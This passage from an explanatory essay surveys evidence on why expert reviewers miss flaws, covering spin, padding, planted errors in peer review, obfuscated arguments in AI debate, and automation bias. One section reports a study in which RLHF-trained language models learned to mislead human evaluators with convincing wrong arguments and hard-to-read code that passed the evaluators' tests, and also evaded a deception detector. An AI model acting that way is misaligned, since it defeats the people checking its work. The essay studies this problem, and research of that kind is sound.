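| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

Readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not give higher ratings on average when the equation was included, but there were only 69 of them, so an increase of about three points can't be ruled out. The medical group was too small to support a conclusion. The other groups clearly gave higher ratings on average, but individual scores varied by about 20 points, so the equation explains little of any one person's rating.

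The abstracts came from anthropology and sociology, so the humanities and social science graduates were probably closest to the subject. They were still impressed, while people trained in mathematics were not. Knowing the field the decoration comes from seems to protect a reader, and that may not be the field of the paper. The software engineer judging the failure calculation in the forty-page report is in a similar position to the sociologist.

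Experience of reading research didn't help. Participants who had read more than 100 research reports raised their ratings for the equation at least as much as those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson did not test whether training in mathematics, rather than some other difference between these groups, protects people. He suggests that people may be impressed by whatever they don't understand, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber has called the guru effect.

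### Spin in medical abstracts

Readers are more likely to come across spin than a planted equation. In medical publishing, spin means reporting a trial so that the treatment looks more beneficial than the results show. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 heart trials that had not shown a statistically significant effect on their main outcome, and found spin in the conclusions of 48% of the abstracts and 54% of the main texts. Only 2 of the 35 reports in the systematic review *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* examined how spin affects readers.

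The best-known test is the SPIIN trial, which Boutron and colleagues reported in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). They took published abstracts of cancer trials with a non-significant main result and a spun conclusion, and rewrote each one without the spin. They then randomly assigned 300 experienced clinicians, who had published trials, run them or reviewed French national grants, to read one version or the other. The clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports an average of 3.6 for the spun version and 2.9 for the rewritten one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.71 runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the measured one.

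The clinicians who read the spun abstracts also rated the trials as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1). They apparently noticed a problem but still thought better of the treatment. They were more interested in reading the full article too, which should be a safeguard, but the heart-trial figures suggest they would often find spin there as well.

Spin often removes information as well as changing the wording. Some of the spun abstracts never identified the main outcome, reported it incompletely, or reported only the favorable secondary results. Readers can reach the wrong answer because of these omissions, even if the style doesn't sway them.

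A Japanese trial called DOCTOR partly separates these causes. Its organisers randomly assigned primary care physicians to read an abstract with or without an overstated conclusion. Where an abstract didn't report its main outcomes properly, they added them, so that a careful reader could see that the conclusion went too far. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) reports that the physicians' judgements were generally sound with or without the overstatement. The two trials addressed different questions, since DOCTOR had physicians rate how valid the conclusion was, but together they suggest that showing readers the main result removes much of the harm.

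Soundness on average still leaves room for a lot of individual mistakes. Tsujimoto and colleagues counted a score of five or more out of ten as accepting the conclusion. On that rule, 127 of the 286 physicians who read an overstated conclusion accepted it, a false acceptance rate of 44%. Experience of leading a clinical study made a difference:

| Physicians | Accepted an overstated conclusion | Rejected a conclusion without overstatement |
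|---|---|---|
| Had led a clinical study | 33% | 50% |
| Had not | 51% | 37–40% |

(The paper's head count and percentage for the last cell disagree slightly, hence the range.) Research experience lowered the false acceptance rate and raised the false rejection rate, so most of the difference could come from researchers being stricter overall, though they may also be slightly better judges. When a physician who had led a study accepted a conclusion, the likelihood ratio was about 1.5, compared with about 1.2 for the others, but chance could easily produce that gap in groups this small. In both groups, a single physician's approval of an abstract was weak evidence, perhaps because the median physician spent less than three minutes on it.

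Doctors who had been in practice longer were more likely to accept an overstated conclusion. Each extra decade in practice cut the odds of rejecting it by about a third. Tsujimoto and colleagues suggest that younger doctors benefited from the training in evidence-based medicine that Japanese medical schools introduced in the early 2000s. Having a doctorate, attending a workshop on evidence-based medicine or reading five or more abstracts in the past month made no detectable difference. Only 11% of the invited physicians responded, and those who did were probably keener readers of research than those who did not.

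### Padding

Recognising an irrelevant equation takes specialist knowledge, but anybody can notice that a text repeats itself. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested whether experts discount such repetition when they judge peer reviews, using an experiment at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference.

The researchers selected ten reviews of submitted papers and wrote a longer version of each by repeating the headings as introductory sentences, copying the summary into other boxes, spelling out the reviewer's checkbox answers, and pasting in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 to 755 words. They then gave each of 458 people a paper and one version of its review, chosen at random. These people had been reviewers or meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviewing of many papers and recommend decisions) for other papers at the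 same conference, and the conference's text-matching system had found that their own work was close to the paper.

The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. In a pairing of one rating of the long version with one rating of the short version of the same review, the long version was rated higher about 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if length made no difference. The gain was 0.58 points among reviewers and 0.39 among the 124 meta-reviewers, who were too few to show whether meta-reviewers were less affected.

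Evaluators also scored the reviews on four criteria, each on a five-point scale. Padding raised scores most for how well the review covered all the required aspects, by 0.83, which is understandable because a review with text in every box looks complete. But it also added 0.31 to scores for how well the review supported its judgements, although the padding contained no support for them.

The equation raised ratings by about 5% of the scale among Eriksson's readers, spin by about 7% among Boutron's clinicians, and padding by about 9% among the NeurIPS reviewers. The experiments differ too much for the ranking to mean much. Shifts of this size wouldn't save a terrible paper, but they could change a close decision. Padding clearly shifted the ratings of people who were judging work in their own area and had the paper in front of them. But they weren't making a real decision about anyone's paper,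 and might have read more carefully if they had been.

### Framing and the conclusion a reader wants

A persuader can also change the wording while keeping the facts and length the same. In a typical framing test, one group hears that a programme will save 200 of 600 people, and another hears that 400 of the 600 will die. The two descriptions are equivalent, so both groups should be equally likely to choose this programme over a riskier one.

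For *The Biases of Policymakers*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri gave staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development tests adapted from classic experiments. Much like ordinary people, the staff took fewer risks when a choice was presented as a gain than when it was presented as a loss. Their prior beliefs also affected how they evaluated data, an example of confirmation bias. The researchers call this the most striking result, because ideology drove it in people whose explicit mission is to promote impartial, evidence-informed decisions.

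A small group of the British staff later answered the same questions alone and then again after a short discussion in pairs. According to a World Bank brief, discussion improved accuracy by 12% on the confirmation test but barely changed the framing results, because a framing question has no right answer for a partner to point out. Removing a framing effect would probably require showing the reader both descriptions.

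Prior belief also affects whether technical decoration works. Scurich and Shniderman asked about 300 members of the public to judge an invented brain-scan study on the death penalty or abortion. Participants found the neuroscience sound and persuasive when it supported their existing view and poor when it contradicted that view. Scurich and Shniderman note that an earlier researcher found the same tendency in scientists judging the quality of research.

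Goldberg and colleagues found something similar when they asked authors to rate the reviews of their own papers. Authors scored reviews that recommended rejection 1.4 points lower on a seven-point scale than reviews that recommended acceptance, after adjusting for length and for other people's ratings of the reviews' quality. This gap is more than twice the effect of padding. A lack of expertise can't explain it, because these authors knew their papers better than anyone.

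A reviewer who already wants the control system in service may therefore approve a safety report too easily because of its technical decoration, while the same decoration makes a sceptical colleague suspicious. The average of their ratings would show little effect, even though both reviewers judged badly.

### Complex wording before and after language models

In all these experiments the researcher added the decoration, but in real papers the authors do. Complex writing used to be a sign of good work. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined whether it still is. They used a standard readability formula, based on sentence length and syllables per word, to measure the complexity of about 264,000 manuscripts from 2023 onwards, nearly all of them preprints (papers posted before peer review).

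To find manuscripts probably written with AI help, the researchers compared the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from before 2023 and in versions of those older abstracts that a language model had rewritten. They then checked whether each preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The pattern appeared in all three preprint collections in the study, which cover fields from physics to law, and in the review scores of 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

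Among unassisted papers, those that were harder to read by the formula did better, which doesn't fit a simple fluency account, where easier reading earns higher ratings. But Kusumegi and colleagues measured quality by whether reviewers and editors approved of a paper, so the data can't show whether complex writing was a useful sign of quality or biased the reviewers. Reviewers who were impressed by long words would produce the same correlation even if complex papers were no better than simple ones.

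The reversal may have happened because language models make it easy to polish weak papers too. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Their detector misses authors who heavily edit the model's text, and people who choose to use AI may differ from others in ways that affect publication. They worry that editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing will rely more on authors' reputations.

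Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, asks whether reviewers changed how they weigh wording. The correlation between wording and scores can also shift because the papers changed. To separate the two, Zheng used 81,850 machine reviews of ICLR papers from 2018 to 2025, which other researchers had generated within a few months of 2025 from one model family with one prompt. Since the machine's standard was the same for every year's papers, any drift in the correlation between the papers' wording and the machine scores should come from the papers. Zheng subtracted that drift from the drift in 124,615 human reviews and attributed the remainder to the reviewers.

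The measure of complexity was how much long, general scientific vocabulary an abstract contained, excluding the field's technical terms. In 2018–2020, human reviewers scored abstracts in the top tenth for such words 0.075 standard deviations higher than typical abstracts. In 2023–2025, the difference was 0.002. For the machine, the difference was 0.109 in the first period and 0.094 in the second. The same analysis with forty random word lists showed no comparable decline.

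Zheng reports that the weight human reviewers gave to long words fell from +0.142 in 2018 to −0.015 in 2025, but the 2018 figure comes from 922 papers, and the weight had already fallen to +0.018 in 2020 before rising again. The 2018–2020 average was about 0.05, so the preference for long words that reviewers gave up was small. The method also assumes that changes in the papers affect human and machine scores in the same direction. The training data of a model built in 2025 may include the well-known 2018 papers and later opinions of them, but it can't include as much about the 2025 papers. If so, the model's standard was not quite the same for every year.

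Kusumegi and colleagues found that complexity counts against AI-assisted papers, while Zheng found that it no longer affected ratings. Both can be right, since Zheng looked at all submissions together, and a penalty for assisted papers could cancel a remaining bonus for the others. But Zheng had also found a penalty at first, which vanished after controlling for other features of the abstract. It was one of seven findings that Zheng withdrew after further tests. Another was a penalty for promotional language, withdrawn after Zheng noticed that about 72% of the words on the promotional list were standard vocabulary. Kusumegi and colleagues report the same reversal for promotional language as for complexity, so it would be useful to see exactly which words they counted.

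Reviewers still gave higher scores to abstracts that varied their sentence length, which did not affect the machine's judgments. Zheng can't tell whether reviewers discounted long words deliberately, and the study did not test whether their scores became more accurate. It also used only abstracts from one conference in one field, which is limited evidence about experts in general.

Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that journals could use specialised AI reviewers to check claims and methods. Zheng's machine reviews show one way this could go wrong, because they still gave extra credit for long words after human reviewers had stopped doing so. Their scores correlated with human scores at 0.245, which is fairly close to how well human reviewers agree with each other, so a journal that tested its software only by its agreement with human reviewers would miss this bias.

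## Why reviewers miss flaws in arguments that are costly to check

A reviewer who ignores long words, stray equations and padding still has to find the mistakes, and finding a mistake usually takes much longer than making one. An engineer can put a wrong number into the failure calculation of the forty-page report in seconds. To catch it, the reviewer has to work out the right number, which might take an hour and a data file that the report doesn't include. The reviewer also has to check numbers that turn out to be right, because a wrong number looks much like a right one. In three hours, the reviewer can make a few such checks and takes the rest of the argument on trust.

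### Planted errors at the BMJ

To measure how many errors reviewers miss, researchers have planted errors in papers and sent them out for review. For a study published in 1998, Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and two colleagues took a paper the journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied found a median of two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Godlee's team mainly wanted to know whether reviewers find more errors when editors hide the authors' names or make reviewers sign their reports, but neither arrangement made a detectable difference.

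*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a later, larger trial at the same journal. About 600 reviewers agreed to judge three papers, one at a time over several months. The papers were published reports of randomised trials on ways of organising clinical work. The researchers removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each paper. They told the reviewers that the papers were part of a study.

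Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Reviewers found about one of the five minor errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, Houghton's (2022) commentary on the weaknesses of established journals.

Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, in which people aren't assigned to treatments purely by chance. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with under 40% of the others. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context, possibly because these take more work to check. A referee who knows trials can spot a bad method of randomisation from a paragraph of the manuscript, but may have to search the literature to notice that the authors have misjudged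 where their study fits.

If a journal sends a paper to two reviewers who each have a 29% chance of catching any given error, together they will catch about half of the errors. They will catch fewer if some errors are much easier to find than others, because both reviewers will then tend to find the same ones.

Most reviewers still reached the right verdict on these papers. Among those without training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, although they had found only about two of its major errors, because one serious flaw is enough to justify rejecting a paper. A reviewer with an independent 29% chance of catching each of nine errors will miss all nine only about 5% of the time, but will miss the flaw 71% of the time if the paper has just one. A safety report by competent engineers probably has one or two serious flaws, if any, so its reviewer is more likely than the *BMJ* reviewers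 were to miss every one.

A review that finds nothing wrong is therefore weak evidence that a paper is sound. Suppose a sound paper always passes review and a paper with one such flaw passes 71% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1.4, so a clean review raises a reader's belief that the paper is sound from 50% to only 58%.

The 29% could be too low or too high. Some reviewers probably stopped listing errors once they had enough to reject the paper. Others found the published article that the paper was based on, which led some to assume the paper was good and others to realise that somebody had corrupted it and look harder. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer of its major errors than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the averages for later papers come from a slightly better group.

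### Whether training helps

Schroter and colleagues randomly divided the reviewers into three groups. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop on appraising trials, another received a self-teaching package by post, and the control group received nothing. About eight in ten of those who took the training expected it to improve their reviews.

| Group | Major errors found in paper 2 (of 9) | Major errors found in paper 3 (of 9) | Recommended rejecting paper 2 |
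|---|---|---|---|
| Self-teaching package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |

Two to three months after the training, the trained groups found nearly one more error than the control group. About six months later, the gap had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for scores on the first paper and for multiple comparisons. Two editors also rated each review's quality on a five-point scale. The self-taught group scored 0.29 points higher than the control group on the second paper, less than the 0.4 points that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor.

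The effect on recommendations lasted longer. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the control group. But the trial included no sound papers, so it can't show whether training made reviewers more accurate or only harsher.

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten randomised trials, concludes that training may have little or no effect on the quality of peer review. Its error-detection result comes from one trial, in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. These figures closely match those for the third paper in the *BMJ* trial when the two training groups are combined. Cochrane considers the difference a slight improvement, with low certainty, while Schroter and colleagues found that no benefit remained under a stricter analysis. Trained reviewers still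 missed nearly six of the nine errors. Emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how completely authors reported their studies.

A short course can teach reviewers what to look for, but it doesn't give them more time. Reviews in the *BMJ* trial took about two hours with or without training, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Schroter and colleagues mention earlier observational research in which reviewers with long training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. People with years of statistical training can probably check a calculation faster, but they may also differ from other reviewers in ways unrelated to their training.

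Reviewers also decide where to spend their limited checking time, and they seem to spend it on conclusions they doubt. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues, in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals each received one of two versions of the same trial report. The treatment worked in one version and made no difference in the other. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and scored the methods higher in the positive version, although the methods were the same. So reviewers of the positive version missed some errors they could have found.

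Few experiments are as clean as these. In his review of randomised experiments on working peer-review systems (revised January 2026), Kevin Boudreau writes that there has been only limited causal research on peer review. The *BMJ* results come from one medical journal, and the larger trial used papers about organising health care, so the 29% may not hold for a mathematics paper or an engineering report.

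### Flaws that nobody can locate

Godlee's and Schroter's teams knew where the errors were, and a reviewer with enough time and knowledge could have found them. With some arguments, a reader can know there is a flaw and still be unable to find it with reasonable effort. Researchers who study how people could supervise powerful AI systems call these obfuscated arguments.

The problem came up in research on debate, a procedure in which two advocates argue for opposite answers before a judge. In recursive debate, one advocate splits a claim too big for the judge to check into sub-claims. The opponent challenges one, the first advocate splits that one up, and they continue until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The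 critic says that one function returns a wrong value. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the critic objects to a step that calls a software library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, but the critic replies that the version in use behaves differently. The judge now only has to look up which version is in use, without understanding the rest of the program.

This works if the critic knows which sub-claim to challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit a 2020 post by Beth Barnes with describing what happens when the critic doesn't know, and note that the problem arose naturally in earlier experiments.

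Their illustration, also from Barnes, concerns prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. A dishonest advocate says that 8,051, which is 83 × 97, is prime. He sorts the numbers between 1 and 8,051 into ten blocks of about 800 and claims that no block contains a divisor. An opponent who knows the factors challenges the first block. The advocate splits it into ten blocks of about 80, and the opponent challenges the one that contains 83. Two rounds later, the advocate has to claim that 83 does not divide 8,051, which the judge can refute with a calculator.

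Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two random primes of about 300 digits each. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, so both advocates know that at least one of the ten blocks contains a divisor. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on this difficulty. The smaller factor can't exceed the square root of the number, so the opponent can safely challenge the lowest block for about the first 300 rounds, but has to guess a block in each of the roughly 300 rounds that remain. The chance that the single number left at the end is a factor is less than one in 10²⁹⁰. If it isn't a factor, the judge correctly confirms this, and the false claim wins.

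The Miller–Rabin test is a form of verification because it doesn't depend on the advocate's argument. A reviewer can be in a similar position to the honest opponent. If an outside laboratory finds that the control system fails once in a thousand hours, the forty-page report's claim of less than one failure per million hours must be wrong, and the reviewer should say so even without finding the faulty page.

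Without such a test, a reviewer would expect to find no flaw whether the argument is sound or obfuscated. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated would mean rejecting nearly every long argument, including the correct ones. Real reports seldom contain anything like a 600-digit number in which to hide a mistake, so more hours of checking would usually find it. The 600-digit example shows how much harder it can be to find a mistake than to hide one, but nobody has measured how close ordinary technical arguments come to that extreme.

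### Putting probabilities on the steps

One way to avoid the problem, proposed by Brown-Cohen et al. (2024), is to make advocates write out the whole argument in enough detail to answer every plausible objection. For the computer program, the author would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. This gives up the main advantage of recursive debate, which is that the judge and the advocates look at only a small part of the argument.

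Their newer procedure still splits claims but no longer asks the critic to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, splits the claim into sub-claims, and an estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability. Alice then chooses which sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She earns a reward proportional to his error, but only if she names its direction correctly. In most rounds, the error is the difference between the probability Bob gave a claim earlier and the one implied by his new probabilities for its parts. In the last round, a human judges the remaining small claim directly.

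In the 600-digit example, consider only the smaller factor. For about the first 300 rounds, Bob knows that it is in the lowest block, so his probabilities are right and Alice gains nothing from them. Suppose she pursues that block each time, until she splits a range into ten blocks that all seem equally likely to contain the factor. She claims that none of them does. Bob says that exactly one does and gives each a 10% chance. Whichever block Alice chooses probably doesn't contain the factor, and Bob has given that a 90% chance, so he is off by ten points. When she splits that block into ten, he divides the 10% among them and is off by only one point on each. His probabilities stay consistent from round to round, and by the end his error is almost zero, so Alice gains almost nothing from her false claim. Under the older rules she would have won, because Bob couldn't name the block that contains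 the factor.

This is useful only if an honest Alice can also win. Bob could try to stop her by giving slightly low probabilities to many true sub-claims at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by requiring ρ-stability. This means that if each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of coming out wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, however the errors are arranged.

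They illustrate this with the claim that most studies support a drug. If 40 of 60 studies find that it works, at least ten of the 40, or 25%, would have to be wrong to remove the majority. The probability that the conclusion flips is therefore at most four times the average error rate of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. The earlier calculation is less stable because it needs all ten of its steps to be correct. In the worst case it fails ten times as often as any one step, so ρ is 10.

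Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice who can answer every sub-claim, and who splits the problem in a stable way, earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, where d is the number of rounds of splitting. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob can limit her average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, even if her way of splitting the problem is unstable or hides a flaw that nobody can find. Training Alice for reward should therefore teach her to answer correctly.

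The proofs rest on several conditions:

- The human judge is right about the small claims at the end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human mistakes for future work.
- The honest prover needs at least one stable way to split the problem. If every way is unstable, the procedure rejects a correct argument, so it keeps the false acceptance rate low by allowing more false rejections.
- The results are about averages over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any single one.
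- The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but the method it uses to construct him needs the true answers and can't actually be run. Training would have to find him some other way.
- The limit on how much computing Bob needs contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. That is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the condition suits conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in much of empirical science. It suits mathematical proofs badly because one wrong step can invalidate a proof, so the researchers suggest that debaters might have to give mathematical sub-claims as proofs that a computer can check. They have not yet trained a model with the procedure or established how often real arguments meet the condition.

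The paper also shows how hard proofs are to check. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. That definition used the probability of each sub-claim given the others, while the corrected one uses the probability of each sub-claim on its own. Three of the researchers on the present version found and fixed the mistake.

### Training a model to win approval

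An advocate can hide a flaw without intending to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the first model until it scores well with the second. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that are hard to check, the training rewards those answers too.

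Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a short program, which the researchers counted as correct only if it passed all of the roughly 34 tests that came with the problem.

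The evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. For the programming task, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

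The researchers used two training signals for the reading task. One predicted people's verdicts on answers and arguments for this kind of question, and the other predicted general preferences between chatbot replies. They didn't have enough human ratings for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this substitute because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

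| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | False acceptance rate, before → after training | All evaluator errors, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on answers | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, even though the share of correct ones barely changed. The false acceptance rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading and 18.3 on programming, a relative increase of about 60% in both cases. The paper's abstract gives these percentage-point differences as percentages. Wen and colleagues calculated the rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that they could compare the two versions on the same questions.

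After training, the evaluators' approval was weaker evidence that an answer was correct. Even if they had accepted every correct answer in the first reading test, the likelihood ratio of their approval would have been 2.4 before training and 1.5 afterwards. The overall error rate of 58.5% was also worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

The evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained model's work. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three tests, so the increase was not limited to a few people.

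Wen and colleagues examined samples of the output and found that wrong answers in the reading task came with more consistent arguments after training. The wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests, and the programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the problem's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version, but only the earlier version's program failed the evaluator's test.

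When Wen and colleagues instead trained the model directly on correctness, it misled evaluators much less often and its answers improved. This suggests that the flawed training signal caused the problem, rather than the training method. They also tried an automatic detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. This kind of detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model.

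This is an early result with small models of about seven billion parameters each. The evaluators in each task had roughly the same skill and worked alone under tight time limits. Wen and colleagues suggest testing people of greater and lesser ability, and asking for more detailed feedback than right or wrong. A specialist with more time would probably accept fewer wrong programs, but an expert who has three hours to review forty pages is also short of time. In the programming task, the model was trained on a stand-in for human judgement rather than on human approval itself. The stand-in correlated with evaluators' verdicts nearly as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 and 0.63).

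### AI reviewers and broken logic

Language models don't tire, so a journal might hope to catch these flaws by having one check every step. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) tested whether such systems detect when a paper's conclusions no longer follow from its results.

They took 133 accepted papers from leading conferences on AI and language processing, and used a language model to list each paper's results, conclusions and main findings and to work out which supported which. The model then broke one of these links in three ways, where the paper allowed it:

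- It overstated a finding, for example by changing a claim to beat certain earlier methods into a claim to beat all existing ones.
- It added a result that the authors had never obtained to a conclusion, such as an even larger improvement on some test.
- It changed a result, such as a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, and left the conclusion as it was.

A reviewer could detect most of these flaws from the paper's text alone, without knowing the field's literature. Dycke and Gurevych made 391 broken versions and, for comparison, 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling, minor grammatical mistakes or a different layout.

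Dycke and Gurevych ran all the versions through twelve automatic reviewers, some of them general language models with a reviewing prompt and others systems built or trained for reviewing. They compared each review with the same system's review of the original paper by the number of comments on the soundness of the research, the share of positive comments, and the overall score. If a system noticed the broken logic, its reviews should have become more critical than they did after harmless changes. None of the twelve showed a statistically significant difference on any of the three measures.

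To confirm that their method could detect a difference, the researchers also simulated an ideal reviewer by adding a comment about the flaw to an existing review and lowering the review's score. This produced a significant difference on all three measures. On a scale that compares the effect of broken logic with the usual variation between reviews, the simulated reviewer scored 1.70 and the best real system scored 0.13.

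Part of the reason may be that the reviews changed a lot even when the edits were harmless. After such edits, between about a quarter and just over half of the points in the original and new reviews overlapped, depending on the system, so a system that noticed an occasional flaw might not stand out. Some of the planted flaws may also have been too mild. Three postgraduate researchers checked a sample and judged that about 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but they often disagreed with one another. Mild flaws would weaken the measured effect, though they are unlikely to hide a large one.

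Earlier studies found that AI reviewers detect around 40% of errors. Dycke and Gurevych think the detection rate depends on the kind of error, because many of the errors in those studies could be found by recalling facts, such as the correct form of a standard formula. The newest models they tested, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, are now well behind the best available, so the result describes the systems of 2025, and later ones may do better. A journal considering a newer system could repeat the test on it, since the researchers have published the altered papers and the method.

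A favourable review from one of the twelve systems gave an editor almost no evidence about whether the paper's conclusions followed from its results. Its likelihood ratio for this kind of flaw was close to 1. Dycke and Gurevych did not give the altered papers to human reviewers, so their study doesn't show whether people would have done better, but the *BMJ* results suggest that people would also have missed many of the flaws.

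Dycke and Gurevych recommend that a human and an AI system write reviews together. The AI would help with background knowledge and the human would check the reasoning. The *BMJ* reviewers were worst at catching errors about a study's context, so the AI's help might be most useful there. Neither study tested this kind of joint review on papers with planted errors.

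## How trusted advice and other people's scores override expert judgement

An editor who pairs a human reviewer with an AI system relies on the human to overrule the system when it is wrong. Experts often fail to do this, even on cases they could have judged correctly alone. This tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking is called automation bias. The reviewer of the forty-page report, for example, might drop doubts about the failure calculation because a software tool marked it as correct. Experts also defer to other people, for example when they see a colleague's score or a famous name.

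### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the researchers presented as the output of an AI system. There was no such system, so they could decide when it would be wrong. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and twelve of the next forty were wrong, according to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the results:

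| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look more suspicious than it was, and they were less confident in their own ratings. When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well. A hospital that measured accuracy only while its software was working properly would therefore not find out which radiologists could catch the software's mistakes.

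The inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. That gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, because the radiologists never rated images without a suggestion. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60% correctly alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

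A smaller study of brain scans did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 cases with and without AI help. The software falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) in some cases. Inexperienced readers rated such scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software and in 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. The very experienced readers resisted the false findings, unlike in the mammography study, but 30 readings per group is too few to show that experience protects against them.

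Some changes of mind after seeing AI output are good ones. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why radiology residents revised their assessments. When they changed the category, their reasons were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI highlighted, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Agreement from an accurate, independent system is some evidence, so it can justify more confidence, but a resident who has not looked at the image again has added nothing to that evidence.

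### Wrong advice from a language model

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically, which might be expected to protect them from automation bias.

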